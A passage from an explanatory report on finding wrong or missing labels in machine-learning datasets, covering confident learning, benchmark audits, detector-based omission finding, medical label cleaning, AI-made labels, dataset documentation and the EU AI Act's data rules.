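| F | Cyclist | 0.30 | 0.70 | Agrees |
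| G | Cyclist | 0.55 | 0.45 | Not counted |
| H | Cyclist | 0.75 | 0.25 | Flagged |

The threshold for each class is the model's average confidence in that class across the items with that label. For "pedestrian" it is the average of 0.95, 0.90, 0.85 and 0.10, which is 0.70. For "cyclist" it is the average of 0.80, 0.70, 0.45 and 0.25, which is 0.55.

The software then counts confident disagreements. Image D is labeled "pedestrian", but the model gives "cyclist" a probability of 0.90, well above the cyclist threshold. Image H is labeled "cyclist", but the model gives "pedestrian" a probability of 0.75, above the threshold of 0.70. The model also favors "pedestrian" for image G, but the probability of 0.55 is too low to count, although a rule that flagged every disagreement would have included it. Separate thresholds help when a model tends to give higher probabilities to one class than to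 another, for instance because that class is more common.

The software also used these counts to estimate the total number of errors. It counted all four "pedestrian" labels, one of them as an error. It counted only three of the four "cyclist" labels, one as an error, so it scaled that one error up to 1.33. The estimated total is 2.33 errors among eight labels, or 29%.

Finally, the software ranks the items, for example by subtracting the probability of the most likely other class from the probability of the item's label. This gives −0.80 for D, −0.50 for H and −0.10 for G, so a reviewer would check D first. Since the estimate is about two errors, the reviewer could stop after H.

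The method assumes that the chance of a mistake depends only on an item's true class, which is false when annotators mostly miss small or hidden people. Its counts can still reveal some faults in the labelling schema, such as overlapping classes. In ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, it estimated that 645 pictures of missiles were labelled "projectile", a broader class. ImageNet also has two classes for the same swimsuit, the maillot.

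### Errors in ten well-known test sets

*Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) used confident learning to flag possible label errors in ten widely used datasets of images, text and sound. Five Mechanical Turk workers then reviewed each flagged item, or a random sample of flagged items in the two largest datasets. They could choose the original label, the model's suggestion, both or neither. The researchers counted a label as wrong if fewer than three of the five workers upheld it.

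On average, the workers confirmed 51% of the flags. They confirmed 275 of 307 in AudioSet, a set of sound clips, but only 15 of 100 in MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. At least 3.3% of labels were wrong on average, and the error rate ranged from 0.15% in MNIST to about 10% in QuickDraw, a collection of doodles.

For ImageNet, the researchers also measured what the software missed. Experts reviewed 934 flagged images and 1,000 unflagged ones, and judged 41% of the flagged labels and 16% of the unflagged ones to be wrong. The software left 89% of the images unflagged, so most of the errors were in the unflagged images. The researchers concluded that nearly 20% of ImageNet's test labels are wrong, rather than the 6% they first reported.

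These figures imply a recall of about 24%. Many of the missed errors were images that fit both the original label and another one. If only images with one clearly better label count as errors, recall rises to about 40%, which still leaves most of them unflagged.

The software saved a lot of work. The crowdworkers took about five seconds per answer, so checking all 5,440 ImageNet flags five times would take about 38 hours. An expert who spent 67 seconds on each of the 50,000 images, the average for experts in this study, would need more than 900 hours.

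Removing the errors that people had confirmed hardly changed the ranking of 34 ImageNet models. But the ranking changed drastically on the images whose labels the workers had corrected. NASNet, a large network, ranked first against the original labels and 29th against the corrected ones, while the much smaller ResNet-18 went from last to first. The researchers suggest that larger models had learned the labeling mistakes that recur in the dataset. They calculated that ResNet-18 would overtake the larger ResNet-50 if the share of images with corrected labels in the test set rose from about 3% to 9%.

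Part of this reversal may come from how the images were chosen. ResNet-50's predictions determined which ImageNet labels were flagged, and an image entered this group only if workers preferred the label those predictions suggested. ResNet-50 and similar networks therefore had an advantage on these images.

### Can other methods do better?

*Benchmarking noisy label detection methods* (Pickler, Kamassury and Silva, 2025) had each method flag exactly as many labels as there were errors. This makes precision and recall equal, so the methods can be compared on one number. The most reliable method uses a single ordinary training run. It averages the model's probabilities over all epochs, then compares the average for the given label with the highest average among the other classes. Networks memorise random wrong labels late in training, so a wrong label's average stays low.

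The table shows the share of errors that this method and confident learning found in data with real mistakes. Crowdworkers labeled CIFAR-10N, and the labels in Clothing1M and Food-101N came from the web.

| Dataset | Wrong labels | Found by counting confident disagreements | Found by averaging over training |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10N, several annotators combined | 9% | 48% | 77% |
| CIFAR-10N, worst labels | 40% | 72% | 87% |
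| Clothing1M | 38% | 58% | 72% |
| Food-101N | 19% | 34% | 65% |

Fixing the number of flags puts confident learning at some disadvantage, because the method normally determines that number. Pickler and colleagues therefore also compared the two methods using the number of flags that confident learning produced, and averaging still found more errors. A simpler version of confident learning, which flags every disagreement, found between 56% and 83% of the errors.

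Even the averaging method missed 13% to 35% of the errors. A company would also have to decide how many labels to check without knowing how many were wrong. These datasets contain everyday objects, clothes and food, so the figures may not apply to scans or street scenes.

### Objects with no label

Confident learning scores existing labels, so it can't find a pedestrian that nobody labeled. Software for driving data therefore usually starts with an object detector. If the detector draws a high-confidence box where the dataset has none, either the detector is wrong or an annotator missed an object.

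A loss-based check uses the loss, the measure of error that training reduces. For a class label, the loss is commonly −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gives to that label. The loss is about 0.1 if p is 0.9 and 2.3 if p is 0.1. In object detection, the software also compares the positions of predicted and labeled boxes. A high loss may mean that a box has the wrong class, is in the wrong place or is missing.

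Penquitt and colleagues tested such methods on the real errors their crowdworkers had found. Three of the methods used predictions from Grounding DINO, the general-purpose detector, and the loss-based check used another detector, Cascade R-CNN. The simplest method listed every predicted box that matched no label, sorted by the detector's confidence. ObjectLab and MetaDetect are more elaborate published methods.

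| Method | Cityscapes precision | Cityscapes recall | KITTI precision | KITTI recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting by confidence | 28% | 44% | 57% | 62% |
| ObjectLab | 24% | 39% | 41% | 34% |
| MetaDetect | 24% | 34% | 51% | 16% |
| Loss-based check | 19% | 41% | 21% | 25% |

Simple sorting did best on both datasets and on two collections of everyday photographs. The loss-based check came last or nearly last, possibly in part because it used a different detector. KITTI's figures are probably higher partly because of the objects in its "don't care" regions, so Cityscapes better shows how well the methods find ordinary omissions. The best method missed more than half of the errors in Cityscapes.

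Ranking still saves work. A reviewer who opened every unmatched box in Cityscapes would find 99.6% of the errors but would have to check about 67 boxes per error found. Ranking the boxes and applying a cutoff reduces that to fewer than four.

In some ways the test favored the methods. The researchers chose the cutoff that gave each method its best balance of precision and recall, which requires knowing which labels are wrong. A proposal also counted as correct if its overlap with the error was only a tenth of the area the two covered together. However, experts found that even the new labels lacked 3.8% of the objects in Cityscapes and 11.6% of those in KITTI, so some apparent false alarms may have been real omissions.

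Earlier research had mostly tested these methods on errors added by a program, and they looked better on those errors. *Learning to Detect Label Errors by Making Them* (2025) instead uses such errors for training. Its detector learned from ten copies of Cityscapes in which a program had corrupted the labels, and then searched for real mistakes. It outperformed simpler methods at finding them but produced more false alarms. A detector trained this way will probably be best at finding the kinds of mistake the program makes.

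In *From Label Error Detection to Correction* (2025), most detector-based methods found 150 to 200 missing objects for no more than about the price of the cheapest human annotation strategy. But up to 66% of the recoverable missing objects went undetected.

### Fixy and the Lyft dataset

A single image gives little evidence about whether a detected object is real. But cars record the same object many times, often with several sensors, and a real truck keeps roughly the same size and moves at a believable speed. *Finding Label and Model Errors in Perception Data With Learned Observation Assertions* (Kang, Arechiga and colleagues, 2022) describes Fixy, a system that uses this information to find missing labels.

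Fixy compares annotators' boxes with boxes that a model predicts from laser scans. It groups boxes that overlap at one moment, then links these groups over time into tracks, each representing one object. To find objects that annotators missed completely, it discards every track that contains a human label. It then ranks the remaining tracks by how plausible their sizes and speeds are, based on the company's existing labels.

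Suppose a model detects an unlabeled truck in two consecutive scans, with volumes of 44.8 and 45.9 cubic metres and a speed of 2 metres per second. Fixy might give these values likelihood scores of 0.37, 0.39 and 0.21. The track's score is the average of their natural logarithms, or −1.17. A false detection whose size jumps from one scan to the next would score lower, so the reviewer would see the truck first.

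The researchers tested Fixy on 46 validation scenes from a public driving dataset released by Lyft. A leading commercial vendor had labeled and checked the data, but the researchers found errors in 32 of the scenes. Fixy's ten highest-ranked candidates included at least one error in each of those 32. In those scenes, 69% of its top ten candidates were real omissions, compared with 39% for hand-written rules sorted by the model's confidence. If Fixy raised as many candidates in the other 14 scenes, where the researchers had found no errors, its precision across all 46 would be closer to half.

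Lyft's data had too many errors for the researchers to count them all, so they measured recall on a single 15-second scene from their own organisation's dataset. Annotators had missed 24 tracks in it, and 18 of these (75%) were among Fixy's top ten candidates for each class of object. Kang and colleagues believe this result is typical, but one scene is weak evidence for that. Fixy also found a motorcycle that both the vendor and an internal audit had missed. It was close to the car but visible for less than a second because other vehicles blocked the view.

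Nobody has tied a crash to these omissions. Fixy can't rank an object that the model never detects, and in these tests it skipped tracks with only one or two detections, which could exclude a person who steps out from behind a van at the last moment. Because it learns what is plausible from existing labels, it may also give a low rank to a real but unusual vehicle.

### Scans and X-ray tags

In medicine, the reviewers' time is often the scarcest resource. Bernhardt, Castro and colleagues (2022), in *Active label cleaning for improved dataset quality under resource constraints*, rank images so that experts can correct as many labels as possible with a fixed number of opinions. Their score has two parts:

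priority = disagreement between the label and the model − the model's uncertainty

The priority is the loss minus the entropy of the prediction. Entropy is highest when the model gives every class the same probability. Suppose three X-rays are labeled "no pneumonia". If the model puts the chance of pneumonia at 95%, the priority is 3.00 − 0.20 = 2.80. At 60% it is 0.92 − 0.67, or about 0.24. At 5% it is 0.05 − 0.20 = −0.15. The experts therefore start with the 95% case, where the prediction clearly contradicts the label. They leave the 60% case for later because it may take several opinions to settle.

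This is an efficient way to correct many labels, but it may not be the safest. A faint pneumonia is harder to label than an obvious one, and it is also the case a doctor would most want the software to get right.

The researchers simulated the process on 26,684 chest X-rays from ChestX-ray14. About 12.7% of the starting labels were wrong when judged against radiologists' later judgments. Most of these errors came from the text-mined labels, and the researchers had added others. They left out the uncertainty term because it made little difference on these images. Ranking with an ordinary network then needed only a third as many new opinions as random checking to bring the labels to 90% correct. Because about 87% were correct at the start, this meant fixing about a fifth of the errors. At best, across the experiments, ranking was four times as efficient as random checking.

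Bernhardt and colleagues recommend cleaning test labels before training labels. Wrong test labels can make the worse of two models look better, as an experiment on everyday photographs showed. With 40% of the test labels wrong, a model with a true accuracy of 69.9% scored 45.9%, while a model with a true accuracy of 65.8% scored 46.5%. Rechecking the 20% of images with the highest priority was enough to put the better model ahead.

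A simpler task is checking the tags that hospitals attach to X-rays, such as the part of the body shown. In *Deep learning models for radiography body-part classification and chest radiograph projection/orientation classification*, Mitsuyama, Takita and colleagues (2025) had two radiologists correct these tags at two institutions. The radiologists changed 3.9% of the body-part tags at one and 12.8% at the other. A model trained on corrected tags from the first institution correctly classified 98.5% of the X-rays from the second.

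That figure measures how well the model recognises body parts, not how well it finds wrong tags. Suppose it disagrees with 1.5% of correct tags and catches nearly all of the wrong ones. If 12.8% of tags are wrong, about nine in ten of the tags it flags will be wrong. If only 1% are wrong, the share falls to about four in ten, because there are many more correct tags for each wrong one. According to Osaka Metropolitan University's *Automatic label checking*, the team plans to retrain the model on tags it flagged wrongly and on errors it missed. The tags are much easier to check than a diagnosis, since a radiologist can see at a glance whether an image shows a chest or a pelvis.

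### When the model has learned the mistake

All these methods look for labels that conflict with a model's predictions. If annotators repeat a mistake often enough, the model learns it and the conflict disappears.

Suppose a dataset contains 500 similar pictures of wheelchair users from behind. If annotators label 100 of them "cyclist" and the rest correctly, a well-trained model will give each picture about an 80% chance of showing a wheelchair user, so the 100 wrong labels will disagree with its predictions.

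Suppose annotators label 490 of the 500 pictures "cyclist" and only 10 correctly. Testing the model on pictures it has not seen doesn't help, because the pictures it trained on contain the same mistake. The model gives each picture about a 98% chance of being a cyclist, so the software accepts the 490 wrong labels and flags the 10 correct ones. If a program then changes the flagged labels automatically, or a reviewer relabels them using the same misleading instructions, the correct labels are lost. Similarly, a detector trained on data with no boxes around people in glass bus shelters will learn to draw none there, so it will produce no unmatched box for a reviewer to check.

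Pickler and colleagues corrupted a fifth of the labels in CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. When the wrong labels were scattered over all the other classes, ranking by the loss at the end of training missed 12.6% of them. When all the wrong labels in a class went to one particular other class, it missed 49.3%. Ranking by the average loss over the whole of training missed fewer, 9.5% and 17.7% respectively. In both cases, 80% of each class's labels were still correct. The wheelchair example is worse because most labels for that kind of picture are wrong.

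Bernhardt and colleagues acknowledge that their method may miss consistent errors, and Peters and colleagues warn that predictions and human labels can agree and both be wrong. A more powerful model isn't necessarily a better checker. On the ImageNet images whose labels were corrected, the models that agreed most with the original, wrong labels agreed least with the corrected ones.

The opposite mistake, flagging a rare but correct label, is also well documented. In the study of ten test sets, software flagged correctly labeled photos of an aeroplane, taken from inside the cockpit, and of a partly visible sewing machine. Such flags do little harm if a person checks them, but much more if a program deletes the flagged items. Co-teaching, for example, discarded every correct example of two uncommon skin conditions.

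One remedy is trusted reference data, a smaller set that experts label using better evidence, such as a biopsy or the next few seconds of video. Engineers then use it to train or test the checking model. As in an audit, the experts need to choose items without relying on the existing labels and be free to reject the original instructions. The error-prediction model at Apple learned from experts' corrections and separated wrong labels from correct ones moderately well, with an AUC between 0.65 and 0.75. But some of those experts had helped write the guidelines, and a label counted as wrong if it broke them, so the model could not find faults in the guidelines themselves.

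Another remedy is to check the labels with a model trained on different ones. The X-ray tag checker had not been trained on the second institution's tags, so it could not have learned that institution's habits. Grounding DINO had not been tuned to KITTI, and it could detect objects that KITTI's makers had left out. Bernhardt and colleagues suggest combining several different types of model. They also found that it helps to train a network on unlabeled images first, since it can't learn wrong labels from those. But even two models from different companies can both fail to recognise a powered wheelchair if neither was trained on many examples. And if the schema has no class for powered wheelchairs, a model restricted to that schema can't suggest the right label.

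Whichever method a team uses, it should have people check a random sample of the labels the software did not flag. Without this step, the ImageNet study would have reported an error rate of 6%. To find rare errors, the team should also check targeted samples.

### Labels made and checked by AI

AI models increasingly produce labels as well as check them, and they can do so very quickly. A language model may decide, for instance, whether a post is abusive. In *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) had Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 label 100,000 conversations between people and chatbots by whether the chatbot had failed the user. They note that a person may need extensive research to judge even one such conversation properly.

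To test the labels, Opus and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 judged the same 10,000 conversations. When they read the conversations directly, they agreed on 86% (kappa 0.62). These two models and a third then tagged each conversation for signs of trouble, such as a frustrated user, and the tags were compiled into a short report. When Opus and GPT-5.4 judged only the report, they agreed on 94% (kappa 0.84). When they saw both the report and the conversation, kappa fell to 0.77.

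Potts and Sudhof chose the report alone because it gave the highest agreement. That may be reasonable for finding broad patterns, which was their purpose. But two annotators who read the same summary will tend to repeat its errors, and agreement fell when they could also see the conversation, which suggests that some of their agreement came from sharing the summary. These figures don't show how often the labels were right. They also come from labeling conversations, so they are weak evidence of how well the same models would label a scan or a street scene.

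Agreement between models can be misleading because it can rise even as more wrong labels go unnoticed. Suppose one model labels 10,000 posts as abusive or harmless and gets 5% wrong, and a second model with the same error rate checks them. If their mistakes are independent, they agree on about 90% of the posts, and only 25 wrong labels go unnoticed. If the second model repeats half of the first one's mistakes, they agree on 95% of the posts, and 250 wrong labels go unnoticed.

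Models can share mistakes because they learned from similar text and images, or because one learned from the other's output. Suppose a carmaker lets a detector draw the first boxes, has people correct them, trains a new detector on the corrected boxes and then uses it to check the dataset. The new detector will probably repeat any omission that people did not notice. Potts and Sudhof had the advantage of annotators much more capable than the older chatbots they were judging. They point out that this advantage disappears when the task is to monitor the most capable models in real time.

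Human reviewers who see a suggested label may not judge independently. Penquitt and colleagues compared crowdworkers' answers with and without a suggested class. For kitchen objects in one photo collection, workers chose a class about 17 percentage points more often when it was suggested. Suggestions had no such effect in KITTI, perhaps because cars and pedestrians are easier to tell apart. Having reviewers label the item without seeing the suggestion, as in a basic audit, avoids this bias but takes up some of the time the AI was meant to save.

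## Does dataset documentation help to catch bad labels?

Dataset documentation describes where a dataset came from and how people labeled it. An auditor can use it to decide where to look for wrong labels, and an engineer can use it to decide whether the labels suit a new purpose. It can't show which individual labels are wrong.

### What the forms cover

*Datasheets for Datasets* (2018) proposed the datasheet, now the best-known form of dataset documentation, when machine learning had no standard one. A datasheet is a list of questions that a dataset's makers answer in prose. *Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories* (Rondina, Vetrò and De Martin, 2025) turned these questions and a few others into a checklist. It covers the labelling procedure, the people who did the labelling and their pay, known errors, and an erratum listing corrections made since release.

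Dozens of other forms followed. *From Reflection to Repair* (Reynolds-Cuéllar, Wong-Villacres and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 59 publications on such tools. Data Cards are general-purpose summaries for readers with any background. CrowdWorkSheets focus on annotators, including how much their identity and experience matter for the task. Some forms are designed for health data, though one team warns that its form may be less useful in other fields. Croissant, a newer standard, stores the answers in machine-readable fields, including ones for the number of labels per item and any analysis of label quality.

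A form is only as useful as its answers. These two invented entries describe the same driving dataset.

| Type of entry | Text |
|---|---|
| Uninformative | "Trained annotators labeled the images under detailed guidelines. We checked quality throughout, but some errors may remain." |
| Useful | "Forty employees of one vendor drew the boxes after two days of training, using version 3 of the instructions (attached). Rule 12 tells them to ignore any figure in glass. Two people independently labeled 2,000 of the images. Kappa was 0.91 for cars and 0.55 for wheelchair users. An expert rechecked 300 wheelchair users and found 60 labeled 'cyclist'. We have not rechecked the others." |

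A reviewer who read the second entry could challenge rule 12 and have someone recheck the remaining wheelchair users. The first entry gives a reviewer nothing to act on. But most studies of documentation measure only whether an answer is present, so they would count both entries as complete. One indicator in *TEDI* (2025), for instance, is whether a document mentions inter-annotator agreement, so a dataset with very low agreement could satisfy it.

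### How often the information is there

*CroissantMiner* (Arda, Yavuz and colleagues, 2026) examined 602 papers that introduced datasets, mostly popular ones. The AI model Claude Sonnet 4.5 filled in the Croissant fields from each paper, and people checked its answers for 102 hand-picked papers. The table shows the share of papers that contained each kind of information.

| Information | 102 papers checked by people | 500 papers read only by the model |
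|---|---|---|
| How the data was annotated | 93% | 85% |
| Analysis of annotation quality | 67% | 43% |
| Number of labels per item | 57% | 41% |
| Annotator demographics | 43% | 30% |
| Annotation platform | 34% | 34% |

Most papers describe the method, but far fewer give evidence that it worked. The second column includes any mistakes the model made. Neither group is representative of datasets in general.

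Annotator training is documented even less often, at least in language processing, where Kunilovskaya and colleagues found it reported for under a fifth of annotation tasks. Researchers reported annotators' language proficiency for only 24.0% of tasks. Without that information, readers can't tell whether content moderation annotators understood the dialect they were judging. Papers on subjects such as hate speech mentioned language skills slightly more often, but their reporting was not systematically better overall.

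Someone who downloads a dataset may never open the paper that describes it. Rondina and colleagues therefore checked the download pages of 100 popular datasets, 25 from each of four sites. On Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and datasets, 44% of the pages had some information about the people who labeled or processed the data, while none of the pages on the other three sites did. Hugging Face's template has tags for this information, which probably explains much of the difference, but a tag may give very little detail. None of the 100 pages had an erratum.

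Less popular datasets have worse documentation. *The State of Documentation Practices of Third-party Machine Learning Models and Datasets* (Lang Oreamuno, Khan and colleagues, 2023) found that 71.5% of all 6,758 datasets on Hugging Face in July 2022 had no documentation page, or "card". In a random sample of 321 cards, only 12% had information about the annotators. These figures imply that about 3% of all the datasets had a card with this information, although some datasets may not have had human annotators.

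*Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI* (2024), a later analysis of 7,433 dataset cards, found that 86.0% of cards for the 100 most downloaded datasets had all the recommended sections, compared with only 7.9% of cards for datasets with no downloads. A company that needs pictures of powered wheelchairs may have to use an obscure dataset, and is then unlikely to learn who labeled it. Hugging Face has since grown to more than 500,000 public datasets, so current rates may differ.

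### Medical reporting guidelines

Medical researchers have their own checklists, which cover the reference standard in more detail. CLAIM, the Checklist for Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging, has authors define the reference standard, justify their choice and describe who annotated the images. STARD-AI, for studies of diagnostic accuracy, also covers whether the people who applied the reference standard knew the AI's answer. TRIPOD+AI, for models that predict a diagnosis or an outcome, has authors explain how they assessed that outcome and, if the assessment required judgment, describe the assessors' qualifications.

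Authors often leave these details out. *Systematic review of research design and reporting of imaging studies* checked 186 studies of AI for cancer imaging against the CLAIM reporting checklist. Only 25% defined the reference standard adequately, and 3% explained why they had chosen it. In 40%, the authors reported that a radiologist with relevant specialist expertise had annotated the images, and in another 32% they mentioned a radiologist without specifying their expertise.

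Poorly reported labels can still be good. Half of the 186 studies used a strong reference standard, usually tissue examined under a microscope, so some had better labels than their descriptions suggested. An author can also describe a weak reference standard perfectly. *Performance of Commercial Deep Learning-Based Radiation Dose Optimization Software in Pediatric Radiology* points out that CLAIM is meant to make studies transparent and reproducible, not to measure their risk of bias.

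A study's total score on a reporting checklist can hide the omissions that matter most for labels. In *The accuracy and quality of image-based artificial intelligence for muscle-invasive bladder cancer*, the median study met 64.1% of the items on the CLAIM checklist, but only 6.3% of studies met the item on the choice of reference standard. *AI in radiological imaging of soft-tissue and bone tumours*, a larger review, found that 325 studies averaged 98% for the title and abstract but only 52% (19.8 of 38 points) for the methods section, which includes the reference standard. Scores rose over the years. The STARD-AI (2025) and TRIPOD+AI (2024) reporting guidelines have had little time to affect published studies.

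### Does documentation change what people do?

Documentation could record a fault that a team already knows about, prompt the team to look for faults, or prevent harm. Each of these effects needs separate evidence.

Documentation can record known faults. Rasch and Pai disclosed that their schema left out mopeds, and Roboflow disclosed the duplicated boxes in its corrected driving dataset. But none of 100 popular download pages had an erratum, which suggests that makers seldom record faults after release. At least some of the 100 datasets probably had errors, since Northcutt and colleagues found wrong labels in all ten of the well-known test sets they checked.

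The best evidence that documentation prompts people to look for problems comes from an experiment in *Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics* (Boyd, 2020). Boyd asked 23 machine learning engineers to think aloud as they considered an invented project in which a jewelry chain wanted to recognize repeat offenders by their faces. They received 171 photographs, 71% of them showing men and 89% showing white people, and some engineers also received a datasheet. Those with a datasheet noticed ethical problems earlier and more often, and relied on it heavily to understand them.

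This is encouraging, but the experiment was small and did not test whether the engineers could find wrong labels. The engineers were also reading a datasheet, whereas the claim about prompting a team usually concerns the people who write one. *Understanding Machine Learning Practitioners’ Data Documentation Perceptions, Needs, Challenges, and Desiderata* did have 14 practitioners at a large technology company answer questions from a datasheet, but the aim was to learn what they needed from such forms, not to count the faults they found.

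Kunilovskaya and colleagues tested whether a checklist leads authors to report more about their annotation. The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), which runs the main conferences on language processing, introduced one in 2022 with questions about data, annotation and ethics. The researchers calculated the share of relevant details about an annotation task that each paper reported, then compared the trend before and after that year. Reporting had improved steadily from 2018 to 2021. It rose modestly in 2022, but the study found no evidence of a substantial immediate improvement, and progress then slowed.

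The comparison has no control group, so reporting might have leveled off sooner without the checklist. Some authors may also have changed their habits earlier because of a similar checklist at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. In 2026, NeurIPS also required every dataset submission to include a Croissant file with information on responsible AI. Researchers who compare papers from before and after this change should also check whether the answers are informative and the labels improve.

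No known experiment or field study shows that documentation led a team to find more wrong labels or prevented harm from a deployed system. Creators of documentation tools often claim that the tools make AI more transparent and accountable. Reynolds-Cuéllar and colleagues reviewed 51 tools and found that the original proposals generally offered no evidence of these effects, although other researchers later evaluated some of the more widely used tools. Thirty of the 51 tools came with no mention of involving users or other affected people in the design.

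### Why a completed form can mislead

The people who document a dataset can report only what they know. If an annotator privately decides to skip any figure that is hard to make out, the dataset's makers may never hear about it. Munir and colleagues describe ground truth as the product of many choices, often invisible ones. If a team shares some rules only in meetings, a datasheet that quotes the official instructions may describe rules that the annotators did not follow.

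*Rethinking Data Quality for AI-Driven Systems* (Gopinath, Bosch and Holmström Olsson, 2026) shows how hard it is for one team to describe a whole dataset. It draws on interviews from April to June 2026 with 16 practitioners at nine organizations, more than half of them in automotive and safety-critical AI. Teams could usually explain their own sources, models or checks, but nobody was responsible for the evidence connecting them. A fault could therefore pass through several stages that each looked correct.

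One engineer described lane markings placed incorrectly in laser scans. An automatic check could not catch these errors, and there was too much data for people to inspect it all. The team instead looked for suspicious labels using a model trained on those same labels, so this check could miss any mistake the model had learned. A datasheet might still truthfully report that the team had checked every label.

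Another practitioner worked with crash recordings. The most severe crashes destroyed the recording equipment, so a collection of 10,000 crashes could lack the "10% most important" ones, which the practitioner said included 95% of fatal accidents. A question about missing data on a form would help only if someone had noticed the gap. These interviews show ways documentation can fail, but not how common such failures are.

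Timing is another problem, because a team that only starts a datasheet at release has little chance to rewrite a bad annotation instruction. Seedat, Imrie and van der Schaar (2022), in *DC-Check*, object that datasheets improve documentation after the fact, and propose a checklist for use before and during development. The creators of datasheets also wanted teams to start before collecting any data, so the objection is partly to how people use datasheets.

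Automating documentation could reduce the work but also remove some of its value. Of the 51 tools in the review by Reynolds-Cuéllar and colleagues, 26 automate at least part of the process. The creators of datasheets advised against automation because they wanted people to reflect as they wrote. Arda and colleagues tested 24 systems that fill in Croissant fields from papers, and found them far from reliable for long answers that draw on several parts of a paper. No such system could recover an annotation instruction that the paper omits.

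Documentation can also go out of date or get separated from the data. *Reusable Templates and Guides For Documenting Datasets and Models* (2021) warns that people may make harmful decisions if nobody updates the documentation when a dataset changes. Copies make this worse. For example, if someone added a warning to the original page of the Udacity driving dataset, it would not automatically appear in the many copies on GitHub.

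Seedat and colleagues describe how, early in the Covid-19 pandemic, researchers compared scans of Covid-19 patients with a widely used collection of chest scans. Many did not realize that the scans in this collection came from children, and their models learned to distinguish adults from children instead of detecting the disease. The labels on the scans could all have been correct. A note of the patients' ages could have prevented the mistake, but only if it had stayed with the data and the researchers had read it.

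### Documentation as evidence

The case for documentation is stronger when it is meant to make a later investigation possible. In the imagined bus shelter crash, a dated copy of the instruction about glass and a record of the software versions it affected would give the investigator a place to start. Without these records, the investigator would depend on what people remember, and the annotation vendor may no longer work for the company. Little information can be available, as in Waymo's recall report, which does not identify who left the road edge off the map.

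Such records matter more as carmakers adopt end-to-end models, which turn camera images directly into steering and braking. With separate modules, an engineer can check whether the car detected a pedestrian before asking why it didn't brake, but an end-to-end model may have no intermediate output to check. One practitioner told Gopinath and colleagues that it was hard to tell whether a wrong action came from the images, the training data or the model itself. Another said that "any data without lineage is not trustable", meaning data without a record of its origin and changes.

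Even inaccurate documentation can help if it is specific enough to check. Oakden-Rayner could challenge the labels in ChestX-ray14 because the dataset's makers had published figures to compare with the X-rays. A statement that the labels were "high quality" would have been much harder to disprove.

Arda and colleagues provide a more recent example. People created their reference standard by correcting answers from Claude Sonnet 4.5, which could favor that model. To test this, they repeated the process for ten papers, starting from answers by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 instead. On a scale from 0 to 1, GPT-5.4's score rose from 0.673 against the original reference standard to 0.930 against the new one, while Sonnet 4.5's fell from 0.824 to 0.634. They therefore left Sonnet 4.5 out of their main ranking. If they had written only that "human experts validated the labels", readers would have had no reason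 to suspect a problem.

Tracing a wrong label to the person or program that made it requires a record for each item, not just a description of the whole dataset.

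## What does the law now require of those who make and use labels?

Neither the EU nor the US has a general rule requiring companies to record who made each label. The EU's AI Act mentions annotation and labelling, but its rules on data do not apply until December 2027 at the earliest. Until then, bad labels fall mainly under general rules about unsafe products.

### What the AI Act requires of data

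The AI Act places its heaviest duties on providers of "high-risk" systems, meaning the companies that develop these systems or sell them under their own name. The European Commission's *Article 10* gives the data rules as amended in July 2026. A provider must manage its training, validation and test data to suit the system's purpose. This includes annotation, labelling, cleaning, design choices, possible biases, gaps in the data and assumptions about what the data are meant to measure. The datasets must be relevant to that purpose, representative enough for it and, "to the best extent possible", complete and free of errors.

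These duties cover the design of labels as well as annotators' mistakes. If the US program that used health costs as a label for illness were a high-risk system in Europe, its developers would have to examine the assumption that costs measure illness. Datasets must also reflect the place where the system will operate, so a labeling schema with no category for trams would fall short in a city that has them.

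Article 10 does not define "error", so regulators and courts will have to decide whether the word includes a label that follows a bad instruction. The broader reading, which includes such labels, seems more natural because the article's standard for datasets depends on the system's purpose, and street images with no boxes around people in shelters are incomplete for a pedestrian detector. If only departures from the instructions counted as errors, the labels in the bus shelter example would contain none. Nobody can test the broader reading in court until the rules apply.

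The article sets no maximum error rate, and "to the best extent possible" is open to interpretation. A provider whose street images lacked as many boxes as those in Cityscapes could argue that no annotator finds every half-hidden pedestrian. A regulator could answer that simple software can find many such omissions with little human checking. As such tools get cheaper, the same wording may require more of providers.

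Providers must also prepare technical documentation. Under the European Commission's *Annex IV*, it must include, where relevant, datasheets that describe where the training data came from and how the provider labeled and cleaned it. It must also describe the test data and include signed and dated test reports. National authorities and approved assessors can examine all this, but the provider doesn't have to publish it.

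Annex IV does not mention annotators' qualifications, agreement between them or a measured error rate. But the documentation must be clear and complete enough for an authority to assess whether the system complies, so it would be risky for a provider to write only a sentence about "trained annotators" and "detailed guidelines".

### Which systems it covers, and from when

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the EU AI Act to postpone its rules for high-risk systems, mainly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. According to the law firm Cooley, the amendments entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first of these rules would have applied. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for uses listed in Annex III of the Act (previously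 August 2026) and 2 August 2028 for regulated products (previously August 2027).

| System | Treatment under the AI Act | When Article 10 applies |
|---|---|---|
| Software that sorts emergency patients by urgency | High-risk use listed in Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
| Software that finds disease in scans, if an outside body must assess it | High-risk medical device | 2 August 2028 |
| AI safety systems in cars | High-risk, but mostly left to vehicle law | Not directly |
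| Filters that remove abusive posts | Not a listed high-risk use | Not at all |

The EU intends to add to its vehicle legislation, "in due course", requirements that correspond to the AI Act's. Until it does, Article 10 does not bind a carmaker that trains a pedestrian detector. Makers of medical devices could also be spared some of the AI Act's duties. By August 2027 the European Commission must specify where existing product law already gives equal or better protection, and it may then limit the corresponding duties, including those in Article 10.

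Older systems can escape the data rules for years. A company that lawfully sells the first copy of an X-ray program in July 2028 can keep selling the program without complying, as long as the design does not change significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design stays the same. The amendments don't settle whether retraining a model on corrected labels counts as a significant change. If it does, a company that finds bad labels in an old product would have a reason not to correct them, although medical device law would still apply.

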